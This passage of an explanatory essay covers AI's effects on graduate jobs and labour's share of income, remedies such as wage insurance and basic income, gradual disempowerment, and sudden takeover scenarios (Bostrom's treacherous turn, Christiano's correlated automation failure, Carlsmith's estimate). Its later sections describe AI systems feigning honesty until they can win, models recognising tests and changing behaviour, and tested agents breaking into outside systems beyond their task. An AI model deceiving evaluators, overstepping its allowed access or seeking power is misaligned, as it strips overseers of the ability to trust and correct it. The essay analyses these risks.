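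Fairlie and Wu chose the summer because that is when new graduates look for work, and gradu、unemployment is normally almost two percentage points higher then than in the rest of the year. Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 might face the highest graduate unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu found no such spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. When they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking, the unemployment rate was nearly two points higher, but it still showed no significant increase in summer 2026.

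Both results can be true because people can lose access to an occupation without becoming unemployed. A graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a restaurant is missing from the count of programmers but has a job. In the payroll data, the decline in exposed occupations reduced the employment of 22-to-25-year-olds by about six percentage points over three and a half years. Growth in other occupations offset most of that, so their total employment fell by only 1.9%. Fairlie and Wu's sample also leaves out graduates who go back to university because they can't find a job.

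A gap that had reached 15% by July 2025 was already affecting graduates in one of the summers that Fairlie and Wu used for comparison, so a further slow increase would be hard to see. Their study is strong evidence against a sudden wave of graduate unemployment in 2026, but much weaker evidence against a gradual reduction in the jobs open to graduates.

Remote work is another possible explanation. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that hiring of junior staff began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. He suspects remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. Fairlie and Wu also find some link between graduate unemployment in 2026 and occupations that people can do from home. In the payroll data, however, accounting for remote work only reduces the 18-point decline to about 15 points.

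A general slowdown is another possible explanation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, although they are less likely to work in exposed occupations. When firms neither hire nor fire much, people without a job suffer most, whatever AI can do. That probably explains part of why beginners in general are struggling, but it is a weaker explanation for a gap between beginners in different occupations, especially one that has kept widening for more than three years.

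Norway has similar access to AI but does not show the same pattern as the United States. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) draws on records of all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.3% in the least exposed. Norwegian firms may use AI differently or find it harder to adjust their staff, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that AI caused the whole American gap.

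The latest American figures do not point to mass displacement either. ANI's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that employers hired 5.4 million people in September and laid off or discharged 1.6 million, both little changed. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should also be rising unusually fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that it grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, close to its average since 1947.

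Some industries show signs of change. In information, professional services and finance, which use AI most heavily, annual productivity growth has risen from 2.2% to 5.0% since 2022, according to an analyst cited in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026). The same article describes a Goldman Sachs report that links AI exposure to unemployment in professional fields beyond technology. However, productivity, or output per hour, can rise because firms produce more or because they employ fewer people, and these industries account for only about 15% of jobs.

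### Who receives the income

AI could also make workers worse off relative to company owners without putting many people out of work. The usual measure is *labour's share*, the part of the economy's output or income that goes to workers in pay and benefits. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported on 5 November that labour's share of output in American business outside farming was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

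A week later, Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) gave the record low as 52.8%, in the second quarter, a figure from a September release by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The agency has since revised its data back to 2021, and the lowest figure in the series is now 53.0%, so labour's share did not recover between the two quarters.

A broader Commerce Department measure, which covers the whole economy, puts pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. On that measure, 2026 is likely to be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

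AI cannot have caused most of the long decline in workers' share of national income, because most of it happened before ChatGPT. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that, on the business measure, the share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. Economists attribute the decline to earlier technology, imports, weaker unions and the rise of very large companies that need few workers. Some of it also comes from accounting, since many partners in law and investment firms now receive their earnings as business profits.

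AI may have contributed to the recent part of the fall, even without causing unemployment. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, notes in the Hindustan Times that AI can do some of the work of highly paid people. A computer science graduate may still find a job, but for less pay. Spending on AI also increases the profits of technology companies, which employ few people. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about six times as much profit as the retailer Walmart in 2025, with less than a tenth of the staff.

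Workers' share of income can fall even while their pay rises. Real hourly compensation in American business rose by 1.0% in the year to the third quarter, but productivity rose about twice as fast. According to Barr's figures, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*, the richest 1% of households own about a third of wealth and the poorer half own 2%. If income shifts from work to ownership, that half has almost nothing to gain.

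Barr thinks much depends on competition between AI companies. If AI becomes cheap and widely available, small businesses can use it to grow and customers get lower prices. If a few companies dominate, they can keep more of the savings as profit. In the translation example, that would mean the smaller price cut, and higher sales would be much less likely to save jobs.

### Remedies for temporary and permanent displacement

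The main proposals differ in whether they expect displaced people to find decent work again.

| Remedy | How it works | Displacement it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Teaches people the skills for another occupation | Temporary | Needs an occupation that AI will not soon take over |
| Wage insurance | Pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job | Temporary | Does nothing for people who never had the first job |
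| Taxes on capital | Raise money from profits and machines instead of pay | Either | Companies may invest less or move profits abroad |
| Basic income | Pays everyone a regular sum without conditions | Mainly permanent | Very expensive at today's level of output |
| Shared ownership | Gives everyone a stake in companies or an investment fund | Mainly permanent | Takes a long time to build |

Retraining is the obvious answer if AI removes some occupations and expands others, and Barr considers training and help with finding new work important for limiting the damage. The Stanford results suggest a difficulty for young people, who are losing ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, which is mostly what courses teach. They lack experience, and an apprenticeship or a subsidy for first jobs would provide it more directly than another qualification. This would help as long as firms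 still want experienced people later.

Encouraging evidence for wage insurance comes from an American programme for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. It covered half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to $10,000 over two years. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and that the programme paid for itself. Wage insurance would suit an experienced accountant displaced by AI, but not the graduate in the unemployment story, who has no previous wage to insure.

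Taxes on capital could help whether displacement is temporary or permanent. If it is temporary, they could stop the tax system from favouring machines. Lower corporate taxes make equipment cheaper relative to hiring, so a firm may automate a task even though the machine is no better than the worker. Removing that advantage would discourage so-so technologies in particular, although a badly designed tax would also discourage useful ones. If displacement is permanent, governments would need the revenue, because those that rely on taxing pay would lose much of their income just as more people needed support.

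A basic income does not require anyone to find another job, which makes it attractive in the severe version of the story. Its cost is the main obstacle today. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, around a tenth of national income and about three-quarters of domestic corporate profits before tax. A basic income would be much easier to afford in Restrepo's world, where output keeps growing with computing power, than in a mild transition where output barely changes.

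Critics also fear that people would stop working. In an American experiment run by the research group OpenResearch, people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. That is a small loss while their labour is valuable, and it would not matter in an economy that hardly needs human labour. But the experiment cannot show how people would live if there were no jobs to return to.

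Shared ownership would give people capital income directly. Alaska does this on a small scale by investing part of its oil revenue in a fund and paying residents a yearly dividend from the returns. A national fund could do the same with shares in AI companies. It would work best if the government bought the shares before AI made them much more valuable, when it would still be unclear whether the fund was necessary. The fund is a reasonable hedge, because the public would still own the shares if mass unemployment never came.

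Politicians could reduce the payments from either a basic income or a public fund. Alaska's politicians, for example, have often paid a smaller dividend than the original formula would have given. Workers today can strike if their pay falls too far, but people whose labour nobody needs would have to protect their income through politics alone.

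## How could people lose control without any single disaster?

People can protect their income through politics only while governments still respond to them. Two accounts describe how governments could stop responding without a coup, a war or a rogue machine. In Paul Christiano's account, AI makes institutions extremely good at hitting targets that no longer match what people want. In the other, called *gradual disempowerment*, institutions stop needing people and so have less reason to serve them.

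### Getting what you measure

*What failure looks like* starts with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. Someone can do this by trying many approaches and keeping the ones that work. They can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live well.

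Institutions already find it easier to pursue goals they can measure than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores best. Suppose a city judges its police by the number of complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. At first the police improve both figures by catching criminals. Later they improve them by hiding failures and discouraging complaints.

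For a while, people notice such tricks and correct the measure or ban the worst behaviour. But as the systems grow more complex, people can no longer find the faults themselves, so they use AI for that as well. They have to choose this AI by its results on some measure, so a city might end up with the software that writes the most reassuring reports about its police. Eventually, many automated systems also resist large-scale reform because it would make their targets harder to meet.

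People never all agree that things have gone wrong. They really do get richer for a time, and the changes look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Appearing prosperous is itself one of the targets. Populist movements demand reform without knowing what to change, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", as opposed to the "bang" in the essay's second part, where AI systems seek influence for themselves.

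The AI systems in the whimper, the first part of Christiano's essay, may understand the world and plan ahead. In a discussion of Richard Ngo's *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Christiano explained that he had not meant to say anything about whether they were narrow or agentic. People work by trial and error in this story because they have to choose between systems they don't understand. Greater intelligence would therefore not solve the problem by itself. A system could understand that residents want less crime and still pursue lower crime figures instead.

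Ngo doubted that organisations with measurable goals would win. A firm that maximises this year's revenue, for example, may go bankrupt and lose to one that grows sustainably. Christiano replied, reasonably, that long-term profit and survival are measurable too. Competition hurts firms that misjudge their own interests, but not firms that profit from manipulating their customers.

### When a bad measure does harm

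A measure can be inaccurate and still be useful. Suppose the city gives each possible policing strategy a score *U*, which equals the strategy's true value *V* plus an error *X*. Both *V* and *X* follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. The city adopts the strategy with the highest score. When *V* and *X* are jointly normal, as they are here, the average true value of a strategy with score *U* is

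$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(U)} \cdot U$$

With independent errors, the covariance is 0 and the variance of *U* is 2, so on average half of any score is true value and half is error. The best of 10 strategies has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. For the best of 1,000, these rise to 4.58 and 2.29. The gap between score and value more than doubles, but so does the value, so the city still gains by searching harder. Choosing with a perfect measure would give higher true values, 1.54 and 3.24.

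The gain can disappear if a few errors are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) takes its name from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. It proves that if *X* is independent of *V* and has a sufficiently heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, and the tail of *V* is sufficiently lighter, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V + X \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

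With normal errors, a very high score usually comes from a good strategy and a lucky error together, but with heavy-tailed errors it usually comes from one huge error. In that case, the city learns almost nothing about the strategy from the score. If it accepts only extremely high scores, its choice will be no better or worse for residents than a random one, and the search will have been wasted.

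Selection does harm when strategies raise the score at the expense of true value. For example, police officers can improve their crime figures by talking victims out of reporting crimes, but this takes time away from catching criminals. We can represent this tradeoff by giving the error a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.75 with true value. Their covariance is then −1.5 and the variance of *U* is still 2, so the average true value for a given *U* is −*U*/4.

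| | Best of 10: score | Best of 10: true value | Best of 1,000: score | Best of 1,000: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent error | 2.18 | 1.09 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Manipulation of the measure | 2.18 | −0.54 | 4.58 | −1.15 |

The scores are the same in both rows, so the city cannot tell from them whether its policing is improving or getting worse. It needs a separate check, such as a survey of whether residents have been victims of crime. Researchers could detect the bias in the American hospital algorithm because they had records of patients' health as well as their costs. The decline Christiano describes therefore happens only if the targets are inaccurate, the best-scoring strategies damage what people want, and people lose the independent checks that would reveal the damage.

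Chatbots provide some evidence that people can approve of things that aren't good for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to find ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. In some, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. A few users later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

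Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. A company that trained its models on approval alone could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. Sharma and colleagues also found that these conversations made up a growing share of those users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. The study mostly measured the potential for harm to individuals, so it supports the first step of Christiano's account but doesn't show that a society could lose the ability to correct itself.

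### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without people's labour, attention and consent. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

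People can buy a cup of coffee because they earn money from their own work, and because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and much of their influence over what firms produce. Competition speeds up the change, since a firm whose staff check every decision is slower than a rival that lets AI decide. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours imagines, in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, a board that overrules its AI and sees the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. Employers and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire, which would make people easier to replace even before the AI is ready.

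Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power from an absolute one. After a relative loss, people may live comfortably on dividends or state payments while a growing share of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. After an absolute loss, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because automated firms outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has so far depended on people to carry it on. Harmful ideas and customs can spread, but a community that follows a ruinous ideology tends to fail, and the ideology fails with it. AI could keep spreading such an ideology without a healthy community behind it. It could also test new forms of entertainment and propaganda faster than people learn to resist them. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training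 data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce Sydney-like behaviour in models from other companies. The character did little harm, and it spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and often respond to them less. The same could be true of a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. Even in dictatorships, soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and automating their work would remove that check. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws.

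Kulveit and colleagues argue that even a healthy government's attempt to repair a broken economy can move the problem into politics. If wages disappear and the state pays everyone a basic income, citizens rely on the state for money at a time when it no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation can use their money to influence voters and lawmakers.

Christiano describes what could happen if developers fail to make AI do what people intend, but gradual disempowerment could happen even if they succeed. A media company's AI may hold viewers' attention exactly as the company wishes, and a ministry's AI may carry out the ministry's policy as written, yet the result can still move away from what most people want. More accurate measurement would help a great deal with Christiano's problem, but it would do much less for citizens whom an efficient state no longer needs.

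### Would owners and voters defend themselves?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the researcher Tom Davidson, argues that even if human wages vanish, the money could still go to people, because people own the companies and AI systems do not. If AI earns no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if it does, governments can tax those wages. The owners can use AI to invest on their behalf, and as consumers they can reject culture that harms them. Davidson finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power if they could ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser what was about to happen. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

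Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so owners would depend on the state even more than they do now. People can also formally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax office, for example, collects revenue in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, with officials approving whatever it proposes. If it served one leader personally instead, a republic would become a dictatorship, and voters wouldn't gain in either case.

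The royal comparison is weaker than it looks because, as another participant in the discussion pointed out, English kings lost their power in ways closer to a violent takeover than to a slow drift that nobody noticed. Charles I lost a war and was executed, and James II lost his throne. But Kulveit's question about whose instructions a government's AI would follow still stands, because a truthful adviser protects a president only if the adviser works for the president.

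Davidson's objection is strongest for people who already own a lot. The poorer half of American households own so little that even a perfectly loyal AI investor would preserve almost no influence for them. Davidson agrees that most people could lose power while a small elite kept it, which he calls power concentration. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether the elite would eventually lose power too. The answer matters for the long-term future and for choosing remedies, but the unemployed graduate would be powerless either way.

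Wider ownership of AI companies would help. In 2025, someone answering on Kulveit's behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since made its stock market debut, as The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The public can now legally buy shares in at least one of the three companies, but people without savings still can't afford them.

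### Does competition have to erode control?

Davidson thinks competitors could agree to keep people in charge. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish another for breaking an agreement. AI could also help them negotiate. Governments can also regulate companies within their borders.

Davidson then tries to make the best case against his own view. In this story, hundreds of people across about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs would all have to agree. One country's AI cannot confirm that another's will keep a promise without inspecting its training data and code. The other country refuses because it fears the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets. Meanwhile, people who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it. Davidson finds this story more convincing than he expected, particularly if the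 AI is somewhat misaligned, but still thinks changes on such a scale are unlikely.

Another objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related hypothesis that smaller harms could accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both assume feedback only makes matters worse and people watch passively. But workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. The people AI threatens today are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI very differently, so a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

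This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control quietly, but a weaker reason to think they would keep it. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct impact. A government with automated surveillance could also suppress a revolt more easily than one that relied on soldiers. National differences would protect people in cautious countries only if those countries did not fall too far behind, and Christiano and Kulveit fear that they would. Jedlička expects that AI could bring serious social conflict, so his alternative is less predictable than gradual disempowerment but not necessarily safer.

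### Could people take control back?

People delegate decisions all the time, to doctors, judges and central banks, and they can usually change the arrangement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence over society's direction and every realistic means of getting it back. By that test, a ministry that uses AI for nearly everything has not yet lost control if parliament can still replace the system and the ministry can function in the meantime.

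Davidson sees the slow pace as a reason to work on other dangers first, because people will understand the problem better once it begins and AI can help them solve it. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long. If it is good enough to help with research, millions of copies could spend years making their successors better aligned. If it secretly sabotages that research, the danger is a deliberate takeover rather than a gradual decline.

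Ngo had similarly asked Christiano why people couldn't just replace the systems with better ones. Christiano answered that researchers might keep trying and failing. Serious investment might begin only five or ten years before AI transformed the world, and people might find that they couldn't replace the systems when they finally tried. He thought the gradual loss of control could end abruptly, unless people were too disorganised to fight back. Whether people can reverse a gradual loss therefore depends a good deal on the speed of takeoff. Davidson's advice to wait is reasonable if change stays slow, but if it accelerates, people may run out of time to correct the problem while it still looks manageable.

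Davidson also questions whether people should want to keep control of everything. Human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might make better decisions. On this view, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

In late November 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether people should hand control to AI. The news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed people would and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Days earlier, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that a cure for cancer would be a terrible bargain if people had to give up all control over their future to get it.

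Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI to autocracy and said that efficiency could not justify either. He distinguished AI that runs the world from AI that does a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. But The Straits Times reports that in February he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI.

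Amodei's distinction is reasonable for a car or a drug, but it protects less against gradual disempowerment, because nobody in that account decides to let AI govern. Officials automate the drafting of a law, then the allocation of police, then the hiring of other officials, each time handing over only a task. Anthropic's own work shows how far delegation can go under human authority. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, while Amodei said he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. He did not say where the limit should be, and his rivals' statements don't settle it either. Amodei complained that some chief executives who call AI "just a tool" do nothing different in their products.

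### Measuring influence and limiting delegation

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment. They propose to start by measuring it. Statisticians could record AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. Researchers could estimate how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much popular content it produces. They could also estimate how complicated new laws are, as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand them.

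These are proxies too, and people can manipulate them. For example, a government could pass shorter laws and leave more of the details to software. Several independent measures would be harder to game than one. For armed forces, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests tracking systems over time to detect declining human control before commanders lose it, but notes that the field still needs a formal definition of what to look for. A more direct test might be an occasional drill in which a ministry runs an essential service without its AI to see whether the staff still know how.

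Governments could also limit what people may delegate to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of assets, and taxing revenue from AI to pay for human participation in important sectors. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind countries that don't. A requirement for human approval is also easy to meet in name only, because an official can simply accept every recommendation.

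Other proposals would give people more power instead of restricting AI. Each citizen could have an AI delegate that negotiates and argues for them as fast as opposing AI systems do, though it would have to represent them faithfully. Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, which they would be legally required to invest, spending only the returns. This income would not depend on a new political decision every year, but people would still need courts and police willing to protect their accounts.

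## How could AI kill everyone suddenly?

People have some time to notice and perhaps reverse a slow loss of control, but almost none in the story of sudden catastrophe, because AI can already defeat anyone who might stop it. In the two main versions of this story, either a single system strikes without warning or many systems that people rely on fail together during a crisis.

### One system or many

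Nick Bostrom set out the single-system version in *Superintelligence* (2014). He observes that power helps with almost any goal. A system trying to prove theorems or make money will do better if it has more computers and nobody can switch it off. A capable system with an unintended goal therefore has a reason to overpower its makers. While it is weak, it cooperates, because resistance would only lead them to retrain it or shut it down. Once it has a decisive strategic advantage and expects to win, it stops cooperating and attacks, which Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*.

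In a 2022 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined how the attack might happen. The system gets access to the internet and pays someone, who does not know the client is an AI, to mix some proteins. The result is microscopic machines that spread through the air, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment. He offers this as a minimum, since a system much more intelligent than people would probably think of something better. That makes the claim hard to test, because showing that one method would fail doesn't show that every method would. In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case for general readers in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

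Paul Christiano thought that failure would probably look different. The second part of *What failure looks like* describes developers training AI by searching through a huge number of possible ways of behaving and keeping those that score well. Some of the systems they find may seek influence for its own sake, and these will also score well because a good score gets them more responsibility. If developers then favour systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. For years these systems make money for their owners and give sensible advice, while people hand them more and more control over the police, the army and the economy.

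Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack begins. A few automated systems respond badly and make the crisis worse. Other systems then face conditions they never met in training, and they fail too. Christiano calls this a *correlated automation failure*. Once people can no longer recover from it, the influence-seeking systems have nothing more to gain from cooperating and start competing for control of whatever will be left. None of them has to plan the crisis or be able to defeat humanity alone. Christiano expects a great deal of destruction and a permanent loss of control, though some people might survive. With a fast enough takeoff, he expects something closer to the single-system version.

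### What has to be true

Both versions need the same five premises, but in different forms.

| Premise | One system | Many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reliably produce the intended goals | The system has a goal that conflicts with human survival | Some systems seek influence, and training rewards them |
| AI behaves well while it is weak | It waits until it can win | They stay useful until people cannot recover |
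| Capability grows quickly or out of sight | Essential, or others could respond in time | Less important, since dependence can build up over years |
| AI has the means to overpower humanity | It finds or builds them itself | People have already given them to it |
| There is no second try | Nobody is left to try again | The remaining systems are too capable to remove |

On the first premise, Christiano worries that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. But he is also hopeful because developers improve a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough to gain anything by pretending to have it. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic because developers can only train a system in situations where its mistakes won't kill them, and they need its good behaviour to carry over to situations where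 its mistakes would. The agent that kept going to the coin's old position is a small example of a goal that did not carry over. In research on *emergent misalignment*, training models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour has made them behave badly much more widely.

The second premise requires a system to know something about its own situation. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that some systems will be aware that they are AI and whether they are in training or in use. Models now meet this precondition at least some of the time. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models have sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour, and that the company thinks they may do so more often than its researchers can detect.

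This makes a good test result less reassuring, though it does not show that the models have anything to hide. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is only pretending to share the company's goals, and that an honest model always passes a certain test. If a pretender would fail the test 80% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of pretence to about 2%. If a pretender usually recognises the test and would fail only 5% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9.5%.

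Yudkowsky considers the last premise the main source of danger. The first AI able to kill everyone must already be safe, but its developers will have practised only on systems too weak to do so. Some problems, such as a system noticing that it could replace its programmers, may first appear when they are fatal.

One developer's success would not be enough either. Yudkowsky expected five more developers to reach the same capability within two years of the first. If each of the six had an independent 10% chance of a fatal failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Developers who used the same methods would tend to succeed or fail together, which would bring the figure closer to 10%.

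### Carlsmith's estimate

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used an argument of this kind to try to estimate the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. That outcome is broader than sudden extinction, because it includes slower takeovers by several systems and takeovers that people might survive. Carlsmith gave each of the argument's six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

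| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
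| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

In May 2022 he raised the total from about 5% to more than 10%. Both figures predate ChatGPT, so they are now mostly of historical interest, though people still argue over the method.

One common criticism is that multiplying many premises biases the result downwards. People hesitate to call anything almost certain, and someone who gives each of six premises 90% ends up with only 53%. Each premise should also be judged as if the earlier ones were true, which is hard to do. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would have turned out to be worse at controlling them than most had hoped, so the fifth premise should look more likely than it does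 now. The result also leaves out every route to catastrophe that skips any of the six steps. Carlsmith knew of this bias and added an appendix to guard against it.

A detailed story can also make the estimate too high, because each step can seem more plausible than it is. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to just under 2%. Carlsmith called his own estimate "highly-unstable", which is a good reason not to rely on the total.

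Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of predictions of environmental doom, objects to such numbers in general. It recommends examining the path to a catastrophe and the assumptions behind any precise-looking figure. That complaint is fair for many of the bare percentages that surveys collect, but it applies less to Carlsmith's estimate, because a reader who disagrees with him can identify the premise they dispute.

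### Would the attacker need people?

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. It needs electricity from a grid that people run and repair. Its chips last about five to seven years. Each step in making new ones depends on a few companies scattered around the world, and much of what their engineers know has never been written down. An AI with long-term goals would be risking its future on skills it had never practised. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than they would a hidden goal. An AI without long-term goals might not mind destroying itself, but it would also have less reason to seize power.

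A reader of the essay replied that it leaves out how the AI might try to solve the problem, and that the interesting question is how long the AI would need people. Five years of working chips could be a long time for a system that thinks much faster than its opponents, if it could keep the power on. It could also persuade or force the necessary workers to keep working, although AI Impacts notes that it would need a great many people in different countries to cooperate. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, the AI keeps humanity alive until it has machines to do the work.

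AI Impacts makes a strong case that an AI is unlikely to kill everyone on the first day of an attack, at least while industry depends on human labor. Its case is weaker against scenarios in which an AI takes control first and kills people later, and against Christiano's version, in which many people may survive. But an AI that had to keep millions of workers alive would give them some opportunity to resist, so both robotics and software matter to this story.

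### Would there be warnings?

If AI improves gradually, the first system to attempt a takeover may be too weak to succeed. People would then get the second try that Yudkowsky says they won't have. Some recent incidents look like early warnings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

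The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth case, from January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. People got a warning and learned from it, but part of it took seven months to reach them, even though the model had no apparent plan to hide.

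People also disagree about what such incidents mean. Agents from OpenAI have broken into outside systems too. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes their reasoning after they recognised that an attack went beyond their task: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." He blames companies for training models to score well on narrow measures, which encourages cheating. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. Breakthrough Journal also sees little sign that the agents acted of their own volition.

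In the catastrophe story, a system keeps pursuing a target after recognising that its makers would object. The OpenAI agents did roughly this on a small scale, and it doesn't require volition in any deep sense. Acemoglu's "if" is also a big assumption, since Yudkowsky's main claim is that nobody yet knows how to train a much more capable system well enough. The incidents are better evidence of careless training than of a coming takeover, but a takeover would start with careless training.

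Christiano gives a different reason not to count on warnings. If people are good at correcting small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify expensive precautions. And a system that waits until it can win won't alert people with a failed early attempt.

### Would defenders have AI too?

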